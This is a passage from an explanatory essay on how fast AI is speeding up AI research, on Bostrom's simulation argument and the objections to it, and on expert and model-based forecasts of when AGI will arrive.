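Runaway progress would require the pace of AI research to keep rising, but a company could double its pace once and then hold it there for years. METR compared two periods, so it could show that the pace had risen but not that it would rise again.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks it is more alarming than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubled pace of progress. A model's ability depends on both its software and the computing power used to train it. If each used to supply half of the progress and only software has sped up, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better software takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments has not sped up, researchers'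 work must increase ninefold, the square of three. Her range is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help from AI, and her final estimate is about ten times.

Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models, a figure Cotra finds surprisingly close. The match is weak support because people have misjudged AI's help before. If Tadepalli is right that the supply of experiments grew too, the researchers' own uplift could also be well below ten.

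Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But her calculation also gives a reason to doubt this, because if researchers work ten times as fast and models improve only twice as fast, most of the extra work is lost to waiting for experiments and to harder problems. Doubling the pace again in the same way would require another very large increase in researchers' speed, and nobody has yet measured whether the next models can provide it.

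METR could test whether the feedback loop is strengthening by repeating the assessment in a year. A pace three or four times the old rate, without faster growth in staff or in chips for training and experiments, would be strong evidence that it was. If the pace were still double the old rate, AI's help would have grown just enough to make up for the harder problems, and a lower pace would mean the loop was weakening.

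The second estimate would have to differ greatly from the first to show a real change. The present estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so an estimate of 2.5 next year could come from measurement error alone. METR would also need harder tests, and Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure. Anthropic would have to let METR publish how much computing power went into experiments, or readers would again be unable to check the cause.

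## Claims that we live in a simulation, or that machines will put us in one

Bostrom's simulation argument is the best-known reason for thinking that we live in a computer simulation, but it does not conclude that we do. If it works, at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation ever becomes able to simulate people like us, almost none that can do so wants to, or we almost certainly live in a simulation. Nobody knows whether either of the first two is true. Philosophers who take the idea seriously have put the chance that we live in a simulation at around 20% to 33%, and physicists have so far found evidence only against particular kinds of simulation. People often add that a superintelligence runs the simulation, or that AI will soon shut people inside one, but neither claim follows from Bostrom's argument.

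### Three propositions and a formula

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the possibility that computers will become enormously more powerful. A civilisation with such computers, which he calls "posthuman", could run *ancestor-simulations*, which recreate its own history in enough detail for the people in them to be conscious. If many civilisations did this many times, simulated people would greatly outnumber real ones. He concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

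1. Almost no civilisations at our level survive to become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations are interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

The argument depends on simulations needing only a small share of a posthuman civilisation's computing power. Bostrom estimates that a human brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second. About 100 billion people have lived, for perhaps 50 years each, and he calculates that simulating all their brains would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations. His figures multiply to about 15 times as much, but this makes little difference. A computer with the mass of a large planet could do about 10^42 operations a second, so even at the corrected upper estimate it would simulate all those brains in about 15 millionths of a second.

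Bostrom agrees that nobody could simulate the entire universe down to the smallest particles without radically new physics, but he thinks the simulators would not need to. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, represent distant stars crudely and fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked through a microscope. If a simulated person noticed a mistake, the simulators could edit that person's memory or rewind the simulation a few seconds and try again.

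The share of people who live in simulations is then

*f*(sim) = (*f*(P) × *f*(I) × *N*) ÷ (*f*(P) × *f*(I) × *N* + 1)

where *f*(P) is the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, *f*(I) is the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* is the average number that each interested civilisation runs. Multiplying the three gives the number of simulated histories for every real one, and the 1 stands for the real one.

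| Civilisations that run simulations | Simulations each | Simulated histories per real one | People who live in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 million | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 99.95% |

The last row uses the number of simulations that one planet-sized computer could complete in a year. With numbers this large, most people would live in simulations even if few civilisations ran them, unless practically every civilisation died out first or decided against running them.

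The formula has a mistake, which Bostrom himself helped to point out. It treats all civilisations as having about the same number of people before they become posthuman. Suppose there are only two civilisations. One has a thousand billion people and never becomes posthuman, while the other has one billion people and simulates its history 100 times. The formula gives a simulated share of 98%, but the true share is 9%.

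*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) offers two repairs. The first assumes that civilisations that never run many simulations do not have vastly more people than those that do, for example over a million times more. If those that do typically had 100 billion people, the others would break this assumption only if they sustained a population of 20 billion for around 100 million years without dying out or becoming posthuman. The second repair compares only people at the same point in history, such as those born close to the invention of a particular kind of computer chip. *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments* finds errors in both repaired versions too, and argues that the corrected arguments are much less impressive. The basic idea survives, but it needs more assumptions than the short formula suggests.

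### From a share of people to a probability

Even if 99.9% of people live in simulations, concluding that *you* have a 99.9% chance of living in one requires a further assumption. Bostrom's assumption, which he calls a "bland indifference principle", is that if you know what share of people like you live in simulations, and nothing about your own experiences makes you more or less likely to be one of them, then your probability should equal that share.

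He compares this to DNA. Suppose that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effect. Until you take a test, you should think there is a 60% chance that you carry it. He also points out that if everyone bet that they were living in a simulation, and most people were living in one, most people would win.

People often object that we might be the original civilisation, living before anyone has made a simulation. Bostrom agrees in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that we might be. But if simulated people will eventually far outnumber real ones, nearly everyone who guesses that they came first will be wrong, because it also looks to simulated people as if no one has made a simulation yet.

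### A third, a quarter or a billion to one

In 2003 Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three propositions, which gives the simulation hypothesis a probability of about a third. He did not conclude from his argument that we probably live in a simulation. According to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Bostrom put the probability at about 20% in 2005, and the philosopher David Chalmers suggested roughly 25% in 2022. Bostrom now speaks of a "substantial probability" and prefers not to give a number, because it could sound more precise than it is. He says people often tell him it is obvious which proposition is true but disagree about which one, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

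Musk's estimate is far more extreme: in 2016 he said there was a "billion to one chance" that we live in *base reality*, the world that nobody is simulating, according to *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (Kipping, 2020). To get a figure this low from Bostrom's argument, Musk would have to give at most a one-in-a-billion chance that nearly all civilisations like ours die out, and the same for the possibility that nearly all posthuman civilisations ignore ancestor-simulations. Someone who gives either possibility even a 1% chance should give base reality a chance of about 1% or more, which is ten million times Musk's figure.

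The popular version of the argument therefore takes for granted the two things Bostrom left open. It also usually assumes, as he did explicitly, that a computer program can have experiences. Some of the confusion may come from how he presented the idea to the public. His magazine article *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2003) described the probability of living in a Matrix as "quite high" in its subtitle but "significant" in its text.

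Bostrom suggests that someone as unusual as Musk might have an extra reason to believe he is living in a simulation. If simulators are mostly interested in famous people, they might run many partial simulations in which only those people are conscious. Famous people would then make up an unusually large share of all conscious experience. But Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that simulations of a single person would have to outnumber full ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them. Musk's fame is also little evidence about whether civilisations survive long enough to make simulations.

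### Two objections to the indifference step

In *Are You a Sim?* (2003), the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that even if most people like us are simulated, it doesn't follow that you should believe you are.

Weatherson's main example uses an experience that probably nobody else has had, such as stubbing a toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument. He defines a "suman" as a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who has not. Hardly anyone has had it, so if 90% of people are simulated, about 90% are sumans too. If you don't know whether you are a suman, indifference seems to give you a 90% chance of being one. But if you have had the experience, you can be a suman only by being human, so you would have a 90% chance of being human as well as a 90% chance of being simulated, which is impossible.

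The principle therefore can't apply to every property that you are unsure about. One could reply that you have had the experience, which is relevant to whether you are a suman. Weatherson answers that this might also be relevant to whether you are simulated, because nobody knows how common such experiences are in simulations. Not knowing of any difference between simulated and unsimulated people in this respect is no reason to assume that the experiences are equally common in both.

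Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to Weatherson's use of artificial properties like this one, and there is good reason to doubt that such properties defeat Bostrom's argument. In the DNA case, someone could invent a similar property that combined carrying the DNA with not having had the experience, yet people would still be right to think they had a 60% chance of carrying the DNA. The comparison is imperfect because geneticists have good grounds for thinking that inactive DNA has no effect on what people experience, while nobody knows nearly as much about simulators. Weatherson concludes only that people may reasonably stay confident that they are human, not that they must.

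*On the ‘Simulation Argument’ and Selective Scepticism* (Birch, 2012) makes a more damaging objection. Bostrom relies on scientific evidence about the limits of computers to argue that they could easily run such simulations. But he can apply the indifference principle only by assuming that you have no good evidence that you are a physical human being with two real hands. Birch asks why anyone should trust their evidence about planet-sized computers more than their evidence about their own hands. If we are in a simulation, its makers could have made the laws of physics we observe completely misleading.

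Bostrom answers this kind of objection by arguing that at least one of the three propositions holds whether or not we are in a simulation. If we are not in one, our evidence about computers is reliable and the argument works. If we are, then simulations are possible and the third proposition is true.

Birch had already explained why the second half of this reply fails. If we live in a simulation, it could be the only one. Running it might take a computer the size of a galaxy, in which case most people would still be real. This adds a fourth possibility, that we are simulated but most people are not, and the indifference principle cannot settle how likely that is. Birch imagines someone who hears that 60% of people carry a stretch of DNA, but also that only people without it get accurate information. It is then not clear that this person should put their own chance of carrying it at 60%.

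Birch's objection prevents the argument from giving a definite number, but it does not solve the problem. If you are confident that many civilisations become posthuman and like to run simulations, you can believe that you are not simulated only if you also believe that you are one of the very few real people among an enormous number of simulated ones, which could be true but would be a remarkable coincidence.

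### Why Kipping's answer is just under 50%

The astronomer David Kipping tried to calculate the probability that we live in a simulation without assuming that simulations exist. He combined early extinction and lack of interest into one "physical hypothesis", under which nobody ever makes conscious simulations. He had no evidence favouring either this hypothesis or the alternative, that people do make them, so he gave each a probability of one half.

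If the physical hypothesis is true, we are certainly in base reality. If it is false and there are *N* simulated worlds, the chance that we are in one of them is *N* ÷ (*N* + 1). The overall chance is half of this:

probability that we live in a simulation = ½ × *N* ÷ (*N* + 1)

In Kipping's calculation, the probability that we live in a simulation is 25% with one simulated world, 45% with nine and 49.99995% with a million. It stays below 50% however many simulations there are. Kipping also took into account that humanity has not yet made any conscious simulations, which barely changed the result.

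Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* reported the chances as "about 50–50", but that figure comes almost entirely from Kipping's starting assumption. Giving equal weight to each of Bostrom's three propositions would have produced about a third, and giving conscious simulations a 10% chance of ever existing would have produced just under 10%. Kipping accepts that 50% may be too high, because a world with many layers of simulation is a more complicated hypothesis than one without them. His calculation is more useful for explaining the error in Musk's figure of a billion to one, which comes from counting simulated and real worlds as if we already knew that the simulated ones existed.

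Kipping and Bostrom both think that if humanity began to run ancestor-simulations, we would almost certainly be simulated ourselves, because this would rule out the physical hypothesis. Kipping also discusses a puzzle raised by the physicist Sean Carroll. Each simulated civilisation has less computing power than the one that simulates it, so there is a lowest level where civilisations can't make conscious simulations. Because simulations multiply from one level to the next, most simulated civilisations are at this lowest level. So if we are simulated, we probably can't make the conscious simulations that the argument says civilisations can make. Kipping thinks this is less of a contradiction than it seems, because people at the lowest level could still make impressive simulations without consciousness and infer that better ones were possible elsewhere.

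### Conscious programs and cautious simulators

Bostrom's argument fails if computer programs can't have experiences. Posthuman civilisations could then be common and run trillions of simulations in which nobody experienced anything, so all three propositions could be false. Anyone who had experiences would also know that they were not simulated.

Bostrom assumes that a computer would produce experiences if it copied a brain's processes in enough detail, for example down to the individual synapses that connect brain cells. He calls this assumption widely accepted, though not completely uncontroversial, and his paper does not defend it. He does not make the broader assumption that anything that behaves like a person is conscious. Harris accepts Bostrom's assumption for the sake of argument, but mentions that the philosopher Claus Beisbart doubts it.

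Doubt about whether programs can be conscious lowers the probability of the simulation hypothesis proportionally. If you would give the hypothesis a one-third chance when certain that programs can be conscious, then thinking there is a 50% chance that they can be lowers it to one sixth, and a 10% chance lowers it to about 3%. Musk's figure requires almost perfect certainty that programs can be conscious, in addition to its other assumptions. Dismissing the hypothesis altogether would also take near certainty, in this case that they can't be.

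Harris's own objection is that civilisations may be too cautious to run ancestor-simulations. A civilisation that can't tell whether it is simulated doesn't know how much computing power its own world is running on. If it creates conscious people who go on to create simulations of their own, the added load might overwhelm the computer running all of these worlds. Whoever runs that computer might also shut a simulation down to prevent this. Any civilisation that wants to survive therefore has a reason not to run ancestor-simulations.

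This is a good reason to think that some civilisations would hold back, but it is much less likely to stop nearly all of them. Under the formula, if one civilisation in a billion ignores the risk and runs two trillion simulations, simulated people still outnumber real ones by about 2,000 to one. Harris replies that each civilisation can avoid the danger on its own, unlike climate change, where countries have to cooperate. But a civilisation might decide that its computer can easily handle the load, or it might contain a few reckless people. Bostrom made a similar point about ethics in 2003. Even if posthuman civilisations all came to think that creating simulated people was wrong, they would still have to stop every member who disagreed.

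Harris also doubts that running a successful ancestor-simulation would show that we were simulated ourselves. A simulated civilisation that runs its own simulation could overload the computer it runs on, a risk that doesn't exist in base reality. A simulation that keeps running is therefore some evidence against our being in a simulation with tight computing limits, but little evidence about whether we are in one without them. This weakens the case for the jump to near-certainty in Kipping's calculation.

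### Looking for physical evidence

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage considered what signs we would see if a computer simulated the universe by dividing space and time into a grid of tiny cubes, much as physicists do when they simulate particles. A cubic grid is not the same in every direction, so the most energetic *cosmic rays*, particles from space, might come from some directions more than others. The rays' energies also limit how large the cubes could be.

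This test could reveal or rule out a simulation that used a regular grid with cubes above a certain size, but it could not rule out a finer grid or a different method. Bostrom notes that physicists already use techniques that remove this sort of error from their own simulations, and he thinks covering the whole visible universe with an even grid would be extremely wasteful. Finding such a pattern would not prove that we were simulated, because space itself might have a grain.

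In 2017 the physicists Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin showed that one common method of simulating certain quantum systems can't work efficiently on ordinary computers. Some media reports presented this as proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers, or could produce convincing measurements without calculating the underlying physics.

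Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, asked how much energy a simulation would need. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) starts from two physical limits. The surface area of a region of space limits how much information the region can contain, and a computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase each bit. Together, these limits determine the minimum energy needed to store and process a complete description of any object.

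Vazza applied this to three kinds of simulation. Recording the whole visible universe at the smallest scale known to physics would take more energy than the universe contains. Recording only the Earth at that scale would take about as much energy as would be released by converting every star in a typical *globular cluster*, a dense group of stars, entirely into energy. Each step forward in time would take roughly that amount again.

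He then considered a much coarser simulation of the Earth, just detailed enough to match what instruments have recorded. Neutrinos, particles that can pass straight through the planet, limit how coarse it can be. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects very energetic ones, so he reasons that the simulation has to track them through the Earth's interior. Storing the starting data would take only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But the simulation would have to advance in extremely short time steps, and even a black hole, which in theory could be the fastest possible computer, would take an enormously long time to simulate one second. To keep up with real time, the simulators would need to convert more than all the stars in the visible universe into energy.

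These calculations are good evidence against a detailed simulation of the Earth by people in a universe like ours, but they don't rule out simulators whose universe has different physics. When Vazza varied six physical constants at random, he found many combinations that would let the coarse simulation run in real time on about the power output of a nuclear reactor. He also says that physics can hardly test the possibility that only one person's mind is simulated and everything else is a detailed hallucination.

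The main disagreement is about whether simulators need to calculate so much. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper under the same title, and in an accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they say Vazza's paper does not address Bostrom's basic premise. Bostrom agrees, because his argument never required simulating the whole Earth in detail. Vazza, posting as franco_vazza (2026), joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other they had missed the point, and wrote, "I stand by my take".

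Vazza's best reply is that a simulation shared by billions of people has to be consistent, and that scientific experiments soon force it to include a very detailed Earth. But the neutrino example does not clearly show this, because scientists at IceCube see readings from their instruments, not neutrinos travelling through rock. Simulators might be able to generate suitable readings without calculating the journey, as long as they kept the results consistent with everyone else's. But if simulators can invent any reading and edit any memory, any result fits the simulation hypothesis, so defending it this way makes it almost impossible to test.

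Bostrom thinks a simple experiment is unlikely to settle whether we live in a simulation, but that other evidence could bear on the question. A message in the sky from the simulators would be strong evidence that we do. Progress towards very advanced technology, without any sign of a disaster that destroys civilisations, would be weaker evidence, because it would make early extinction less likely. He also thinks that people should probably not run a decisive test even if they could, because if the simulators wanted to study how real civilisations develop, they might lose interest and switch the simulation off once its inhabitants knew the truth.

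### The claimed disproof

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), four physicists, including Mir Faizal and Lawrence Krauss, make the much stronger claim that the simulation hypothesis is logically impossible.

Faizal and colleagues treat a complete theory of physics as a set of basic rules from which everything else can be calculated. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules of this kind, if it can express ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues also use Alfred Tarski's result that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and Gregory Chaitin's that it can't prove statements above a certain complexity. They conclude that some physical facts can't be calculated and that nature must contain something "non-algorithmic" that makes them true. Since a computer can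 only follow algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, they argue that no computer could simulate the universe.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that this argument confuses proving things about a system with running it. For example, a laptop can run the Game of Life, a simple program in which squares on a grid turn on and off, but no general method can determine whether any given starting pattern will eventually die out. Running the program doesn't require such a method, because each step only involves computing the next one. A simulated universe could likewise contain facts that nobody, including the simulators, could prove.

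Faizal and colleagues' physical examples have the same weakness. They point out that no algorithm can determine for every possible quantum material whether it has a certain energy gap, but that does not show that any material does something a computer can't calculate. They get from unprovable statements to uncomputable physics by adding an extra source of truth to their theory, which they define as something no algorithm can reproduce. Their conclusion follows if this source exists in nature, but they only propose that it does, when they needed to prove it.

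Faizal, Krauss, Shabir and Marino also rely on an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that humans can understand truths no computer can prove. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), a critical essay, agrees that the mathematical limits are important but compares the appeal to non-algorithmic understanding to theology or poetry. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, calls their work important. However, Khan has written papers with Faizal, and they thank Khan for help with their paper, so this support is not independent.

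If nature contained uncomputable physics, an ordinary computer could not copy it exactly. But Bostrom's argument doesn't need an exact copy, so the disproof would still fail unless people inside a simulation could notice what was missing.

### Three claims that people run together

The claim that we already live in a simulation has no date, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Bostrom wrote that even if the claim were true, studying the world would still be the best way to learn how it works, and people should go on making plans as before.

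A more specific claim is that *a superintelligence runs the simulation*. Bostrom thinks this is likely if we are simulated at all, because only an extremely advanced civilisation could create a convincing world with conscious people in it. He imagines its AI inventing details as needed and correcting inconsistencies. But this superintelligence would exist outside our world, and it could be the simulators' tool instead of their ruler. We could infer almost nothing from its existence about when companies here will build a superintelligence, or whether theirs would be dangerous.

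Progress in AI could still affect how likely both claims are. If people built superintelligence and survived, early extinction would be a less likely reason for us not to be simulated. If superintelligence destroyed most civilisations that built it, simulations would be rarer and we would be more likely to live in base reality. The state of AI in 2026 does not show which is true.

The claim that *AI will soon confine people to a simulated world* is a prediction about the future. In the film *The Matrix*, intelligent machines keep human bodies in tanks, use them to produce power and feed their brains an imaginary world. The people in the tanks have bodies outside the simulation, as do the people in the virtual worlds that Kurzweil predicted, so evidence for an ancestor-simulation is not evidence for this scenario. Musk's 2016 remark was about whether we live in base reality now, not whether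 machines will imprison anyone.

This scenario is easier than an ancestor-simulation in one respect, because the machines would have to simulate only what people see, hear and feel, not their brains. Bostrom estimates that human senses take in at most about 100 million bits a second, which takes very little computing compared with simulating a brain. But the machines would need a way to control everything that reaches the brain and a reason to keep their prisoners alive. They would also need enough power to hold people against their will, which would require an AI takeover. Bostrom called the film's version "ridiculous". Its machines keep people as a source of energy, which is an especially weak reason because a human body uses more energy than anyone could get out of it.

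A prediction that machines will put people in a simulation could be checked if it gave a date, the number of people confined and the technology used to confine them. It would need evidence about brain implants and the goals AI systems would have, which the simulation argument does not provide.

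## What forecasters predict and how accurate they have been

Forecasts of when AI will match people at nearly all mental work now range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Most groups whose earlier forecasts can now be checked underestimated how fast AI would improve, and superforecasters made some of the largest errors. But those forecasts were mostly about test scores and revenue, and no one has yet shown that forecasters who predict these well also have good judgement about an intelligence explosion.

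### Asking people and extending trends

The Forecasting Research Institute collects forecasts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the industry. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions.

Another way to forecast AGI is to assume that a measured trend will continue. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight but admits that it is somewhat silly, since every earlier technology industry that grew this fast levelled off. Nobody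 knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, either.

Older extrapolations predicted that AGI would arrive in the year computers matched the human brain's processing power. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method to predict 2010, which he revised to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, got dates in the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version, based on the computing needed to *train* a system comparable to the brain, had a median of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. The early dates look better now than they did at the time, but the method has also produced dates 40 years apart.

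An explicit model combines several trends with assumptions about how they affect each other, such as how much AI will speed up the research that improves it. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a fairly small model of this kind. The predicted date depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI takes over research tasks. The model also predicts that by 2035 AI companies will do 300 to 3,000 times as much research, even if AI never automates the last few tasks.

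### The panel's forecast of AGI

LEAP's most recent AGI forecast comes from a survey conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every occupation that is not mainly physical. It must do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

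The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

Experts' forecasts imply about an even chance of AGI by the late 2050s, after accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't come this century. Multiplying the figures gives a chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These estimates are approximate because the medians come from separate questions. The definition also pushes the date back, because an AI that beat the best professionals in every office job but one would not count.

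The same survey asked about time horizons. On 20 April, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success on METR's test was about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public three. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of three hours and six minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two, more than seven months before the end of the year.

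Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, with a median answer of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Getting from three hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. METR's older, slower estimate for 50% horizons was a doubling every seven months. If 80% horizons grew at that pace, they would reach eight hours in less than ten months, in early 2027. Mythos may have been unusually far ahead of the trend, but progress would still have to slow a great deal for the experts' date to be right.

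The panel's forecasts of AI's importance have risen slightly. It rates AI's likely importance in 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

A later survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period. It did not update the AGI date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. So people may disagree about the danger only because they expect AI to progress at different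 speeds.

### How the question changes the answer

The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics that used two definitions of AGI. The median date was 2047 for machines being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines being able to fully automate every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many of the respondents did not have a settled view. Their answers also depended on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability or given a probability and asked for a year.

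LEAP's AGI question has a different complication because LEAP asks forecasters to predict what its panel will agree on. This makes the question easier to settle, since anyone can count votes, while no test could cover every occupation and people would argue about whether a system qualified. But each answer combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about people. Someone who expects AGI in 2035, but expects other experts to take ten years to admit it, should answer 2045. LEAP is also planned as a three-year project, so respondents had to imagine a panel that might still exist in 2050.

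In an earlier question, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the Forecasting Research Institute mistakenly reported this prediction of the panel's opinion as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

A forecast that 23% of the panel will call progress rapid does not imply a 23% chance of rapid progress. Suppose one forecaster is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both should answer 23%, although the first thinks there is no chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal explained the error in detail, and the institute corrected both its report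 and *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel. The 2026 AGI question asks for a probability and a date, so it does not have this particular fault.

Critics also complained that even the "slow" description was ambitious, since it had AI doing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. One of the report's co-authors replied that some panellists thought AI had already reached that level. Some of the disagreement about 2030 therefore probably comes from disagreement about what AI can do today.

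### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts with an explicit three-stage model. In the first stage, AI learns to do all of a company's coding. In the second, it develops *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results, until it matches the company's best researcher and can replace the whole research staff. The project calls an AI at this level a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help, and the outcome depends on whether its research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. In some simulations superintelligence follows within months, while in others the improvement fades and AI needs many more chips to reach it.

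The original version of the first stage continued METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a length that the forecasters thought would be enough to replace every programmer. A calculation shows how much the forecast depends on the length chosen. It starts with the 80% horizon of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon needed to replace all programmers | If it doubles every 5.5 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
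|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | October 2031 | April 2030 |
| 1 working year | January 2031 | October 2029 |

The full model then adjusts for growth in chips and staff, which may slow, and for AI's help with research, which should increase. It also allows each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last. Only some of its numbers come from data, and the rest are what the project calls intuitive guesses.

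Forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. In June 2025, titotal published a long critique of the model behind *AI 2027*. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project admitted a few mistakes but denied that they made the model bad. In the project's new model, at the end of that year, full automation of coding came three to five years later than in the old one. Most of the change came from rethinking how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding, and less came from new evidence. Eli Lifland's own median was mid-2032, with a 10% chance of a date before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after 2085.

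In the spring, the forecasts moved the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four because measurements showed new models staying on METR's faster trend. He also cut the horizon needed from three years to one, a judgement he made because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the table, the two changes together bring the date forward by two years.

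The biggest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone had sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. At that time Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Now everyone on the team expects one in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

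The AI Futures Project's forecast is much earlier than the panel's, and different definitions cannot explain the gap. The project's milestone is AI as good as the top experts, which is harder in that respect than the panel's milestone of AI better than nine in ten professionals. Yet the project gives at least a 35% chance of reaching its milestone before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only about 20% by 2039. The cost limit and the need for agreement would delay the panel's date, but hardly by decades. The panel also answered before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem and before METR published its Anthropic study, so its next AGI forecast may be earlier.

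Lifland and colleagues checked their new dates with several simple extrapolations. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent pace, it will reach the superhuman level between July and September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do gives late 2027, and extrapolating Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. These methods depend heavily on evidence from one company over about a year, so their agreement supports the dates less than it seems to.

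They also reran the full model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. Half of those produced a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027, three months after the update. But the model had given such a speed-up only a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were as small as 1.3-fold. Keeping only simulations close to 1.7-fold gives too little weight to that possibility, and it relies on the fastest runs of a model that had just failed. The results were slower when the team also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May. The team published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

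Tadepalli thinks people have reacted too strongly to METR's study, because faster AI research is not evidence that AI will soon master other fields. This objection applies to the 35% to 65% forecast but not to the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher.

### A small study of acceleration

Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast, a question much closer to the intelligence explosion. They measured progress by *effective compute*, which counts both extra computing power and better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had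 in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

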